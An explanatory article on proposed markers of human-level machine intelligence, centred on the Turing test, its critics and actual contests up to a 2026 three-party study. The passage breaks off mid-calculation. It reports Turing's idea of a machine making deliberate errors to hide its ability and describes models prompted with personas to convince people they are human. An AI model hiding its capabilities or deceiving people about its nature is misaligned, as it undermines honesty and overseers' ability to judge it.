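# Proposed markers for when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence

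## What a marker of human-level machine intelligence must do

A marker of human-level machine intelligence is an observable event or test result proposed as the sign that machines have matched or surpassed human intelligence. The best known comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Others are based on the jobs machines can hold, their scores across a range of mental abilities, or how much artificial intelligence (AI) research they can do themselves. Many are meant to detect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks, though writers disagree about which humans it must match and on how many tasks.

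### Why forecasts need an event

Forecasters have put dates on the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s, but they haven't always said clearly what would prove them wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts a statement about future AI as a prediction only if events could falsify it. One of its harder cases is a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, because a reader has to search the original paper for what counts as an Omega point and, more importantly in the researchers' view, what doesn't.

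Armstrong and colleagues describe a poor record of AI prediction. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, searched the online literature and found 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave dates. Leaving aside dates beyond 2100, the experts' dates had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the forecaster wrote. Armstrong and colleagues found the dates little better than random guesses. They expected roughly this, because research on expert judgement shows that experts do badly without feedback, and people who forecast AI get hardly any. A marker can't guarantee accurate forecasts, but it gives forecasters a definite event to check their predictions against, and smaller markers along the way let them discover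 their errors sooner.

Policymakers need the event because much of their planning is conditional. They may plan to retrain workers or license developers if machines reach some level. Armstrong and colleagues cite one conditional claim, that a human-level AI which is easy to copy and cheap to run would cause mass unemployment among ordinary people. A minister who accepts this claim still can't act on it without a way to tell that such an AI exists or is about to.

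### Which human, and at what

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used this definition to argue that such a machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Read literally, the definition requires a machine to be far better than the best person in every intellectual field. A machine that beat every living mathematician but wrote only passable novels would not qualify, nor would one that was only slightly better than the best people in every field.

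Matching human intelligence is a much lower bar, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the levels separate names. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His paper also lists well-known forecasts. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in 1996, expected an intelligence explosion by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. These forecasts are about different events, so Kurzweil could be right and Vinge wrong. The dates Good and Yudkowsky gave have passed without the events they predicted.

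The expert is a standard between the average human and the best, and it is harder to apply than it looks because expertise is narrow. A good cardiologist would usually make a poor tax lawyer. A machine that only matched the experts in every profession would still outdo every individual who ever lived. Such a machine has no obvious place on a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers admits that his scheme assumes such a scale, and that someone might deny that any one property deserves to be called intelligence.

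The choice of tasks affects the threshold just as much. Computers in the 1950s already did complicated mathematical work that only very capable people had managed before, so a marker based on calculation alone would have counted them as expert-level. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, had no reason to suspect that parsing English would prove much harder for a machine.

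A marker that requires superiority at every conceivable task is too strict, because no machine could ever meet it. Bruce Edmonds built on mathematical results known as "No Free Lunch" theorems to show that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues reply that a program could still outperform any human in every situation a human would encounter. That is enough for a marker, provided that whoever writes it chooses tasks from human life and specifies them.

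### Behaviour and experience

Most markers are behavioural tests, which consider only what a system does or says, not how it works inside. For his argument, Chalmers defines intelligence in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. That definition is nearly sufficient for an official worried about jobs or weapons.

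It leaves out what many people most want to know, which is whether a machine has phenomenal consciousness. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, define this as subjective experience, the raw feeling of what it is like to be in a certain state. They distinguish it from access consciousness, the ability to use information to reason, report or act, which they think AI systems may already have to some degree.

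Effective consciousness is a weaker notion than phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if it behaves as a conscious being would under any questioning or observation, whether or not it has inner experience. In *Kurzweil debate on consciousness* (2017), Kurzweil uses a closely related concept, "apparent consciousness", which means appearing to be conscious. He argues that a machine needs it to pass a Turing test (any test based on the imitation game), because passing requires a command of human emotion. He says that machines that are merely very good at proving theorems and picking investments would fail.

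### False results and bad timing

A test gives a false negative when it fails a system that has the property of interest, and a false positive when it passes a system that lacks it. If the property is skill at mathematics, failing Kurzweil's theorem-prover for its lack of human feeling is a false negative. Whether a result is an error depends on the property, so the same result can be correct for conversational ability but wrong for consciousness.

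Behavioural markers can produce false negatives in humans too. Chandaria and colleagues cite complete locked-in syndrome, in which a patient is conscious but shows none of the behavioural signs. They also describe what could happen if governments and companies acted on each kind of error. Treating an unconscious machine as conscious could divert resources and rights from people and animals, and could make it harder to monitor the machine for safety. Treating a conscious machine as a mere tool could create a class of beings that can suffer and that anyone may legally delete or retrain. They judge this second outcome potentially more severe. With markers of intelligence, a false negative leaves a government unprepared. A government that reacts to a false positive prepares for an emergency that has not come, and may be slower to believe the next report.

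A marker can also be accurate but badly timed. An early marker occurs before machines match humans and gives warning of it, but becomes a false positive if people take it to mean that machines have already matched humans. A late marker is safer to believe because it occurs only afterwards, but waiting for it delays recognition. Anyone who waited for Good's ultraintelligent machine before conceding that machines had matched an average adult would eventually be right, but possibly decades late. How much this delay matters depends on how fast the stages follow one another. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from average-human AI to AI+, which he called conservative, and thought that "within years" would not be unreasonable.

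### How far a pass should move belief

Philosophers have long been ambivalent about what passing the Turing test would show. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) contrasts the conventional view that the test is hopeless as a sufficient condition for intelligence with the strong sense that a machine that passed would have shown something. These views are compatible if passing is evidence of intelligence rather than proof. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how strong that evidence is.

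The rule starts from a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence. Let H be the claim that a system is human-level, meaning here as capable as an average adult at ordinary mental work. Then:

P(H given a pass) = P(pass given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(pass given H) × P(H) + P(pass given not-H) × P(not-H)]

Suppose a system has a 10% prior probability of being human-level, and that human-level systems pass the test 90% of the time while lesser systems pass 5% of the time. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are human-level and 90 of those pass, while 45 of the 900 lesser systems pass. So 90 of the 135 systems that pass are human-level, which means a pass raises the probability that a system is human-level from 10% to 67%.

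If lesser systems pass 60% of the time and nothing else changes, 90 human-level systems pass along with 540 lesser ones, so a pass raises the probability that a system is human-level to only 14%. Making the test easier for human-level systems hardly helps, since the probability would still be about 16% if all of them passed.

| Human-level systems that pass | Lesser systems that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
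|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 1% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 45% | 5% | 50% | 6% |

More than half of all human-level systems fail the harsh test in the bottom row. Passing it is still far stronger evidence of human-level intelligence than passing the lenient test in the row above. A failure is only weak evidence against human-level intelligence, since it lowers the probability from 10% to 6%.

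How strongly a pass counts as evidence in each row depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. It is 18 in the top row and 1.5 in the middle one. Chandaria and colleagues treat signs of consciousness the same way, as evidence with likelihood ratios rather than as necessary or sufficient conditions.

The prior also matters, and people will disagree about it. Good was a Bayesian, and Gizmodo recounts that he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that evidence could change his mind. No test result can persuade someone who gives machine intelligence a prior of exactly zero.

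### Building a system to pass

How often lesser systems pass a test depends on what their builders were trying to do. Stuart Armstrong argued this in *The flawed Turing test*, published on the web forum LessWrong by May 2013. He starts from Campbell's law (a relative of Goodhart's law), which holds that the more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. He gives the example of a school inspector who quizzes some 14-year-olds on the French Revolution and prime numbers, hears them play Mozart, and is impressed. The inspector then learns that the principal had guessed the questions and that the pupils had studied nothing else for three years, so their good answers are no longer a sign of an all-round education.

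Armstrong then imagines a program designed to track rats across a city, in a world where nobody has heard of the Turing test. If it passed the test, he would consider it very likely conscious or intelligent. A system that was neither would have almost no chance of passing a test it wasn't designed for. But nearly everyone has heard of the Turing test, so he expected the first machines to pass it to be built for that purpose, and he was willing to bet that they would be neither conscious nor intelligent. His argument doesn't fully support that bet, because optimising for a test makes a pass weaker evidence of consciousness or intelligence but doesn't show that the system lacks them.

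One commenter on the post objected that an interrogator may ask anything, so a designer has no specific questions to prepare for. Another saw no way to fake human conversation perfectly without being intelligent. Both points are good when the interrogation is long and open, and Armstrong had already granted that confidence should grow as a test gets longer and more intricate. They carry much less weight for a few minutes of chat in a familiar format, where prepared answers can cover much of the conversation.

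In the same discussion he compared an emulation, which is a working copy of a particular human brain, with a program designed to pass the test by processing masses of data. If both passed, he would call the emulation conscious but want more proof for the program, because the emulation's builders were trying to make an accurate copy and its pass was a by-product. If he is right, a judge needs to know how a system was made, as well as how it behaves, to decide how much passing a behavioural test proves.

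The problem can also arise when no one sets out to beat a test. Chandaria and colleagues call contemporary AI "anthropomimetic", meaning that developers build and train it to reproduce the observable products of human thought and conversation. Such a system will talk like a conscious being whether or not it is conscious, so its talk loses much of its usual value as evidence. Their subject is consciousness, but the reasoning also applies to anything else people infer from a humanlike manner. It applies less when a judge can check the work itself, because the correctness of a proof, for example, doesn't depend on how human its author sounds.

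Armstrong's remedy is to invent varied tests, keep them secret, and examine systems on things their designers did not prepare for, such as calculus for a chatbot or music for a calculus program. This conflicts with what forecasters need. To settle a forecast or a bet, the parties have to agree beforehand on what counts as a pass, and the more exactly they publish the terms, the better developers know what to build for. Loose terms, however, leave room for dispute. After one much-publicised claim of a pass, Armstrong, in *[LINK] The future of the Turing test and intelligence measures*, predicted that such announcements would become common, each accompanied by a long argument about whether the pass was genuine. Examination boards handle a similar conflict by publishing the syllabus and the pass mark but keeping the questions secret.

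## Turing's imitation game of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a test in which an interrogator may ask about anything. The test was meant to replace the question "Can machines think?" He thought that trying to answer that question from the ordinary meanings of the words would lead to taking an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He wanted a closely related question in clearer terms, and he based it on a guessing game.

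### The players and the rules

Three people, and no machine, play the first version of the game. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must finally say which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator get it wrong. Asked about his hair, he might claim that its longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but this doesn't help because the man can write the same.

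Turing then puts a machine in the man's place. He asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman, which sets the score the machine has to match. Some commentators conclude that the machine must impersonate a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, thinks this unlikely, partly because Turing later gives B's part to a man. On the usual reading, the game is a three-party test in which the interrogator questions two hidden players together, one human and one machine, and must pick the human. Turing called these players "witnesses".

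All questions and answers pass through a teleprinter or an intermediary, because Turing wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He saw no more reason to penalise a machine for losing a beauty contest than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Witnesses may boast about their strength, but the interrogator can't demand a demonstration.

The interrogator can ask about a wide range of subjects. In Turing's examples, the interrogator requests a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator also sets a chess problem, which the witness solves after 15 seconds, and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds the witness answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he explains later that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes, because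 perfect arithmetic would give it away. A machine that calculates far better than any human would therefore have to hide its ability. This means the game can show at most that machines have matched people in conversation, not that they have surpassed them.

Turing describes the game without setting a time limit or a number of rounds. He doesn't say how to recruit interrogators or whether to reward them for being right. He also doesn't specify who the human witness should be, though a witness who gives dull, careless answers makes the machine's task much easier than one who works hard to be recognised as human.

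### The five-minute forecast

The paper's best-known numbers are in Turing's forecast. He expected that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. An interrogator who guesses at random is right half the time. A machine's win rate is the share of three-party games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, so Turing was forecasting a win rate of at least 30%. Copeland notes, in his introduction to the transcript of a 1952 radio discussion, that some commentators have mistakenly credited Turing with predicting that machines would deceive interrogators 70% of the time.

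Turing's criterion was the comparison with the man-woman game, whereas the 30% figure was his forecast for the year 2000. A machine could satisfy one without the other. If interrogators confused the man and the woman in 40% of games, a machine with a 30% win rate would fulfil the forecast but fall short of the criterion. If they confused the man and the woman in only 20% of games, a machine with a 20% win rate would meet the criterion without fulfilling the forecast. People who announce that a machine has passed because it fooled 30% of its judges are therefore applying the forecast instead of the criterion.

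Turing's prediction is unusually clear because it gives a rough date, a duration and a number. He thought the game would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage (125 megabytes), half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could write that much in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. He wanted a quicker method and suggested programming something like a child's mind, then teaching it. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and wrote that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

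### The jury version of 1952

Turing described a different test on BBC radio in January 1952, in a discussion with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson (Turing, Braithwaite and colleagues, 1952, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*). A jury replaces the single interrogator and questions one witness at a time, sometimes a man and sometimes a machine. The machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jury, but Turing gave no number. Jurors must not be experts on machines. They may ask anything and make accusations, as a barrister would. The machine may use tricks such as pausing before it answers or making spelling mistakes.

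In Turing's 1952 version of the test, jurors question witnesses one at a time, so a suspicious juror can call every witness a machine. Turing tried to discourage this by having each jury judge many times, with real people among the witnesses. In the three-party test of 1950, an interrogator who mistakes the human for the machine must also mistake the machine for the human, so general suspicion doesn't hurt the machine. Copeland prefers the 1950 version for this reason, and jurors in later contests of the 1952 kind often mistook humans for machines.

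In the 1952 radio discussion, Newman remarked that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said "at least 100 years". In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot cites this answer against what she calls the myth that he expected a machine to pass around the beginning of this century. Copeland thinks the 1952 estimate refers to a more substantial success than the one Turing forecast in 1950. That is probably right, since winning 30% of five-minute games is a modest achievement. But the two forecasts still don't fully agree, because the interrogator of 1950 could also ask anything, and a machine that wins 30% of its games stands some chance. Turing may have grown more cautious, or he may just have been speaking loosely on the radio.

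### Jefferson and the polite convention

In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson had already raised the objection that still troubles people most. He said he wouldn't accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had done so. He dismissed merely signalling pleasure or grief as "an easy contrivance".

Turing replied to Jefferson in the 1950 paper that if no behaviour is ever enough, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. The same reasoning applies to people, since nobody can feel another person's thoughts, and it leads to solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. Turing allowed that this might be the most logical view, but said that it makes communication difficult. A is liable to believe that A thinks and B doesn't, while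 B believes the reverse. People usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about this for ever. Turing was sure that Jefferson did not want to be a solipsist, and so supposed that he would accept the game as a test.

He supported this with the example of the oral examination, or viva voce, which tests whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it parrot fashion. Turing pointed out that this is the imitation game with player B left out. He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written, whose first line compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner says that Christmas is a winter's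 day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call the machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep up such answers. He thought that phrase suited a machine that played back a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

Turing's reply works well against Jefferson's demand for certainty, because nobody can give that kind of proof even about a neighbour. Turing said that there was a mystery about consciousness, but that nobody had to solve it before answering his question about the game.

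It is less clear that the convention should extend to machines. People rely on more than behaviour when they credit each other with minds. Each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can produce thought and feeling, and knows that other people have similar brains, bodies and childhoods. None of this applies to a digital computer, so someone can doubt that a machine thinks without doubting that other people do. Proudfoot defends Turing by pointing out that we don't examine people's brains before deciding that they think, but we may feel no need to because we already know roughly what we would find.

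The convention also doesn't depend on anyone's performance. It covers newborn babies and patients who can't speak, all of whom would fail an oral exam. Turing's proposal is in one way harsher on machines, because they would have to pass an exam to be included.

Turing's remarks on the radio further weaken the case for extending the courtesy to feeling. He told the other speakers that teaching a machine would probably produce something like emotional scenes as a by-product, and that these would differ from the human kind. A machine in one of his imitation tests would therefore "have to do quite a bit of acting". If it must act out human emotions to pass, its displays of emotion are poor evidence that it feels them, as Jefferson had complained. The courtesy is easier to defend for thinking, in the sense of working out sensible answers, because the exchange about Mr Pickwick seems to be an example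 of it. This too is open to dispute, and John Searle's Chinese room and Ned Block's lookup table are the best-known attempts to describe a system that converses well without understanding anything.

### Too easy

The philosopher Keith Gunderson parodied the game in 1964. In his version, the interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to tell from the way someone steps on it whether that person is a man or a woman. A box that drops rocks on the foot might cause just as many wrong guesses. Gunderson's point was that a machine can match the result of a human performance without having what produced it in the human. The parody is a little unfair, since conversation draws on far more of a person's abilities than stepping on a foot does.

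A more damaging version of the complaint concerns the judges. In *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, Philip Ball reports that the expert speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the paper's 75th anniversary largely agreed that the test is meaningless and always was. Ball argues that Turing misjudged human beings, who see minds in mindless things at the slightest provocation. Some users took even ELIZA, a crude chatbot of the 1960s, for a person. The three-party format gives some protection, because the interrogator can compare a weak program directly with a human. But an interrogator who finds both witnesses equally convincing can only guess, and the machine then wins half its games, however shallow the questioning was.

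Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford attacked the design itself in a 1995 conference paper, *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025), they considered the focus on human conversation biased towards one species. They also considered it circular, because the ability being tested is defined only by passing the test. If they are right about the circularity, the organisers of a test have no independent way to discover that the judges are wrong.

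### Too hard

The psychologist Robert French made the opposite complaint in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He accepts that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but he thinks the test is nearly useless because only something that had experienced the world as humans do could pass it. He compares it to a test devised by two philosophers on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They can't define flight, so they agree to certify a flying machine only if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on a radar screen, whatever experiments they run. Bullets and soap bubbles fail, as they should, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses. The test only detects flight that resembles a Nordic seagull's, and French believes Turing's test is similarly limited to humanlike thinking.

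French proposes that the interrogator expose the machine with "subcognitive" questions, which probe the unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. The interrogator first polls people from the same culture and then sees which witness's answers are closer to theirs. One of his examples uses reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog", and he argues that a machine without human experience could not reproduce all such differences. Copeland replies that Turing's interrogator may only ask questions, not use equipment to time the answers. He also thinks that Turing's reasons for excluding experts on machines apply equally to experts on minds.

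The first of these replies doesn't apply to French's other examples, which need only typed questions. He would ask each witness to rate "Flugblogs", from 0 to 10, as a name for a Kellogg's breakfast cereal, and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear or the surname of a glamorous film star. French expects people to find "Flugblogs" an awful name for a cereal because it brings to mind words like "ugly", "thug" and "blob". "Flugly" suits the bear because it suggests "snugly" and "cuddly", and because even the "ugly" in it recalls the Ugly Duckling. A machine can't look these words up, and programmers can't prepare for an endless supply of them. Ordinary words work too. French would give dry leaves about 4 out of 10 as hiding places, and radios 3 or 4 as musical instruments. He argues that banning such questions wouldn't help, because they can't be separated from the ordinary questions that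 any broad test would contain.

In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), the computer scientist Peter Turney tried to show that a machine could get these associations from text. He used a search engine that indexed about 350 million web pages. For the teddy bear, he took the pages containing both "teddy" and "bear" and worked out how many had a word beginning with "Flu" within ten words of "bear". He did the same for the actress and for another of French's examples, an accountant in a W. C. Fields film.

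| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | Pages searched | Rating from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child's teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |
| An accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| A glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |

The ranking matches French's, though French thought the name worked perfectly for the accountant. Turney chose his method before searching and allowed himself one try at each question. But he designed the queries himself, and a search for words beginning with "Flu" would also have matched many teddy bears named Fluffy.

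French and Labiouse replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* by comparing what people and Turney's method judged lawyers to be most like. People rated slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks highest. Turney's method rated computers, cats and telephones highest and put slimeballs and bastards near the bottom. This is a good objection to counting which words appear together, but that method uses very little of the information in a text. Large language models extract far more, and Gonçalves says that they now enable machines to pass the Turing test. If so, machines that have never fallen off a bicycle or smelt fresh bread have passed a test that French thought required having lived a human life. French could still reply that an ordinary conversation is an easier test than a hundred of his rating questions, with the answers compared to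 those of people in a poll.

Turney accepts the point of French's seagull story, that a truly alien intellect would be bound to fail the test, and French (2000) later called the test "too hard and too anthropocentric". Turing himself noted that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow arithmetic would give him away, and asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this a very strong objection, but said nobody need worry about it if a machine can in fact play the game well. Copeland infers that Turing never meant success to define thinking or to be something every thinker must achieve, so a failure tells us little about whether a machine can think.

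Both complaints can be true, because the same test may be too easy for a system trained to sound human and too hard for an equally capable system without that training. Either fault makes a pass weaker evidence of human-level intelligence.

### Gonçalves's defence

Gonçalves, a researcher at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, thinks critics have mostly attacked a test that wasn't Turing's. He lists six common criticisms: the test encourages fooling people, Turing overestimated the judges, the test is a poor benchmark, the paper is unserious or contradictory, imitation is a harmful goal, and passing the test teaches us nothing about AI. He traces all six largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA and in 1966 called his experiment a "striking form of Turing's test". In Gonçalves's account, Turing asked whether a machine could learn enough to converse like a person,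 while Weizenbaum wanted to find the simplest program to which people would still attribute intelligence. The chatbot contests that began in the 1990s followed Weizenbaum's approach.

On the first criticism, Gonçalves goes further than the evidence allows by claiming that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. His best support is a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce a structure intended in advance would be a gross form of cheating. But in 1950 Turing wrote of a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes deliberate errors to confuse the interrogator, and in 1952 he explicitly allowed tricks. The only machines he ruled out in the 1950 paper were those that aren't digital computers. He clearly hoped that a machine would succeed by learning, and he had little respect for canned responses,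 but he didn't make this preference a condition of entry. Gonçalves's condition is still sound advice on how to weigh a pass, and it closely resembles Stuart Armstrong's point about the program built for tracking rats.

Gonçalves is more convincing about the judges. Turing wrote in 1948 that playing chess against a machine feels like facing something alive, and that whether we see intelligence in a thing depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing. So he knew that people are easily impressed. Gonçalves suggests that he still chose average interrogators because experts err in the other direction, and stop seeing intelligence in a machine once they can explain what it does. This answers the charge that Turing was naive, but it doesn't make average interrogators more reliable.

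The charge that the paper isn't serious also came up at the Royal Society, where the English professor Sarah Dillon warned that Turing was "kidding quite a lot of the time". Gonçalves replies that the irony was deliberate and that the odd features of the game were concessions to particular opponents. Turing had been content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence until critics, including Jefferson, dismissed it as rule-bound and demanded mastery of language. Even the man-woman game may be a reply to Jefferson, who had suggested that a real tortoise would expose a mechanical one because a real tortoise's behaviour depends on sex hormones.

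Gonçalves answers the fifth criticism by blaming the social harm of automation on the way economies distribute its gains, an argument that departs somewhat from Turing. He replies to the sixth that machines' success in the test has shown that a system can master human language by learning from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. He asks who would have said beforehand that this required no intelligence. That is a good question for anyone who came to think less of conversation as a sign of intelligence only after machines became good at it. It has less force against French, who wanted a test of intelligence in general and never doubted that a pass would count.

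Gonçalves defends the test as a benchmark and reads the game as a thought experiment that Turing varied to suit each argument. He notes that the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky never contemplated running it. Turing did consider running it. He remarked that it would be easy to use a number of interrogators and compile statistics, and he ended by looking forward to the experiment. But Gonçalves is right that the paper contains several versions of the game and doesn't fix the conditions of any of them. Anyone who uses the game to settle a forecast has to supply a time limit, a panel of judges, a human witness and a pass mark.

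## Turing tests as actually run, 1991 to 2026

### ELIZA and the Loebner Prize

People credited machines with minds long before anyone held a regular Turing test. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which he described in 1966, searched each typed sentence for keywords and used a rule to turn the sentence into a reply. In its best-known script, it played a psychotherapist. If a user mentioned her mother, it might ask her to say more about her family. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". A therapist can answer almost anything with a question, so the program could keep up a conversation without knowing anything about the world. Weizenbaum was dismayed that people confided in it even when they knew what it was. Researchers now call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

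The best-known series of contests began in 1991, when Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, funded it and offered a prize for a program that could persuade judges it was human. Judges held typed conversations with both people and programs and tried to guess which were which (Biever, 2023, *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail*). The contests stopped after 2019 because Loebner had died and the money had run out. A 2012 survey, cited in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025), found that many of the entrants relied on scripted responses and couldn't follow the conversation when a question was open-ended or ambiguous. Critics complained that the prize rewarded deception and ELIZA-style gimmicks, and that untrained judges decided too quickly.

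Judges also took people for machines. In his 1994 critique of the first contest, Shieber recounts that three judges decided that Cynthia Clay, a volunteer who answered questions about Shakespeare, was a computer. One of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. If judges mistake a third of the people for machines, a program that convinces them half the time is closer to human performance than it looks, so organisers need to report how often judges mistake people for machines as well as machines for people.

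### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event at the Royal Society. It had convinced 10 of 30 judges (33%) that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers took their 30% pass mark from a forecast by Turing, not from his criterion for passing. If two of those ten judges had decided otherwise, the rate would have fallen below 30%.

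Critics objected most to the character the program played, a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. In *Tehisaru tajub kaasroboti inimlikkust päris inimesest ehedamana*, Port summarizes their complaint that people make allowances for a child with limited English and little general knowledge that they would never make for a machine. A muddled or evasive answer normally exposes a chatbot, but it seemed natural from this boy, which made it easier for a weak program to pass.

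### Jones and Bergen's three-party games

Large language models, which learn to produce language from enormous amounts of text, were much stronger contestants. Researchers at first tested them mostly in two-party games, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human, with no second witness to compare it with. More than 1.5 million people played one such game, *Human or Not?*, online in 2023. Players had two minutes, and Rahimov and colleagues report that they recognised an AI partner only 62% of the time.

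*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) returned to the format Turing proposed in 1950. Interrogators exchanged messages with a human witness and a machine on either side of a split screen that looked like a messaging app. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates (average age 21) at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers (average age 39) from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator sent the first message to each witness, and nobody could send two messages in a row or write more than 300 characters at once.

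After at most five minutes of conversation, the interrogator said who they thought was human, how confident they were and why. Participants didn't learn after each round whether they had been right. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The typical conversation had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts (the written instructions a model receives before the conversation). The "no-persona" prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied the rules that human players had read, recent news, and facts that other participants would know, such as the rate of pay. The "persona" prompt added a character, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this character after testing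 five prompts and seven models in a pilot study. The baselines were ELIZA and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, without a persona.

| Machine witness | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
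| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 had a persona, interrogators in both groups chose it as the human much more often than they chose the real human. The persona doubled its win rate. The persona was a slangy teenager, and it did even better with Prolific's older workers than with students, so its success was not only a matter of blending in among students. Undergraduates were better than the Prolific workers at judging every machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could use what they had in common with the human witnesses, for example by asking about the latest slang or where to eat lunch on campus.

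Jones and Bergen think a machine deserves credit for a pass even if it needed a prompt like this. They argue that every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and that a model with no prompt would fail trivially by admitting that it was an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, making the prompt unnecessary. This is a fair defence of the claim that the whole system passed, prompt included. But people devised the persona, having worked out what sort of character interrogators would believe. Bergen grants part of this in The Week's *AI has passed the Turing test*, where he says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what doing so would take.

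### When a pass means finding no difference

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators can't tell it from a person. In practice, this means its win rate is not significantly below 50%. A machine can meet that standard because there is no difference to find, or because the researchers ran too few games to detect one.

In the Prolific group, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games, or 42%, which was not significantly below chance. If the interrogators had been guessing, it would have won 38 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(76 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.4, so 32 wins is about 1.4 standard deviations below that average. Jones and Bergen calculate that guessing would produce a result at least this low 9% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant only when that figure is below 5%.

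A 95% confidence interval gives a better idea of how little 76 games can establish. It runs from about 31% to 53%:

0.42 ± 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 76)

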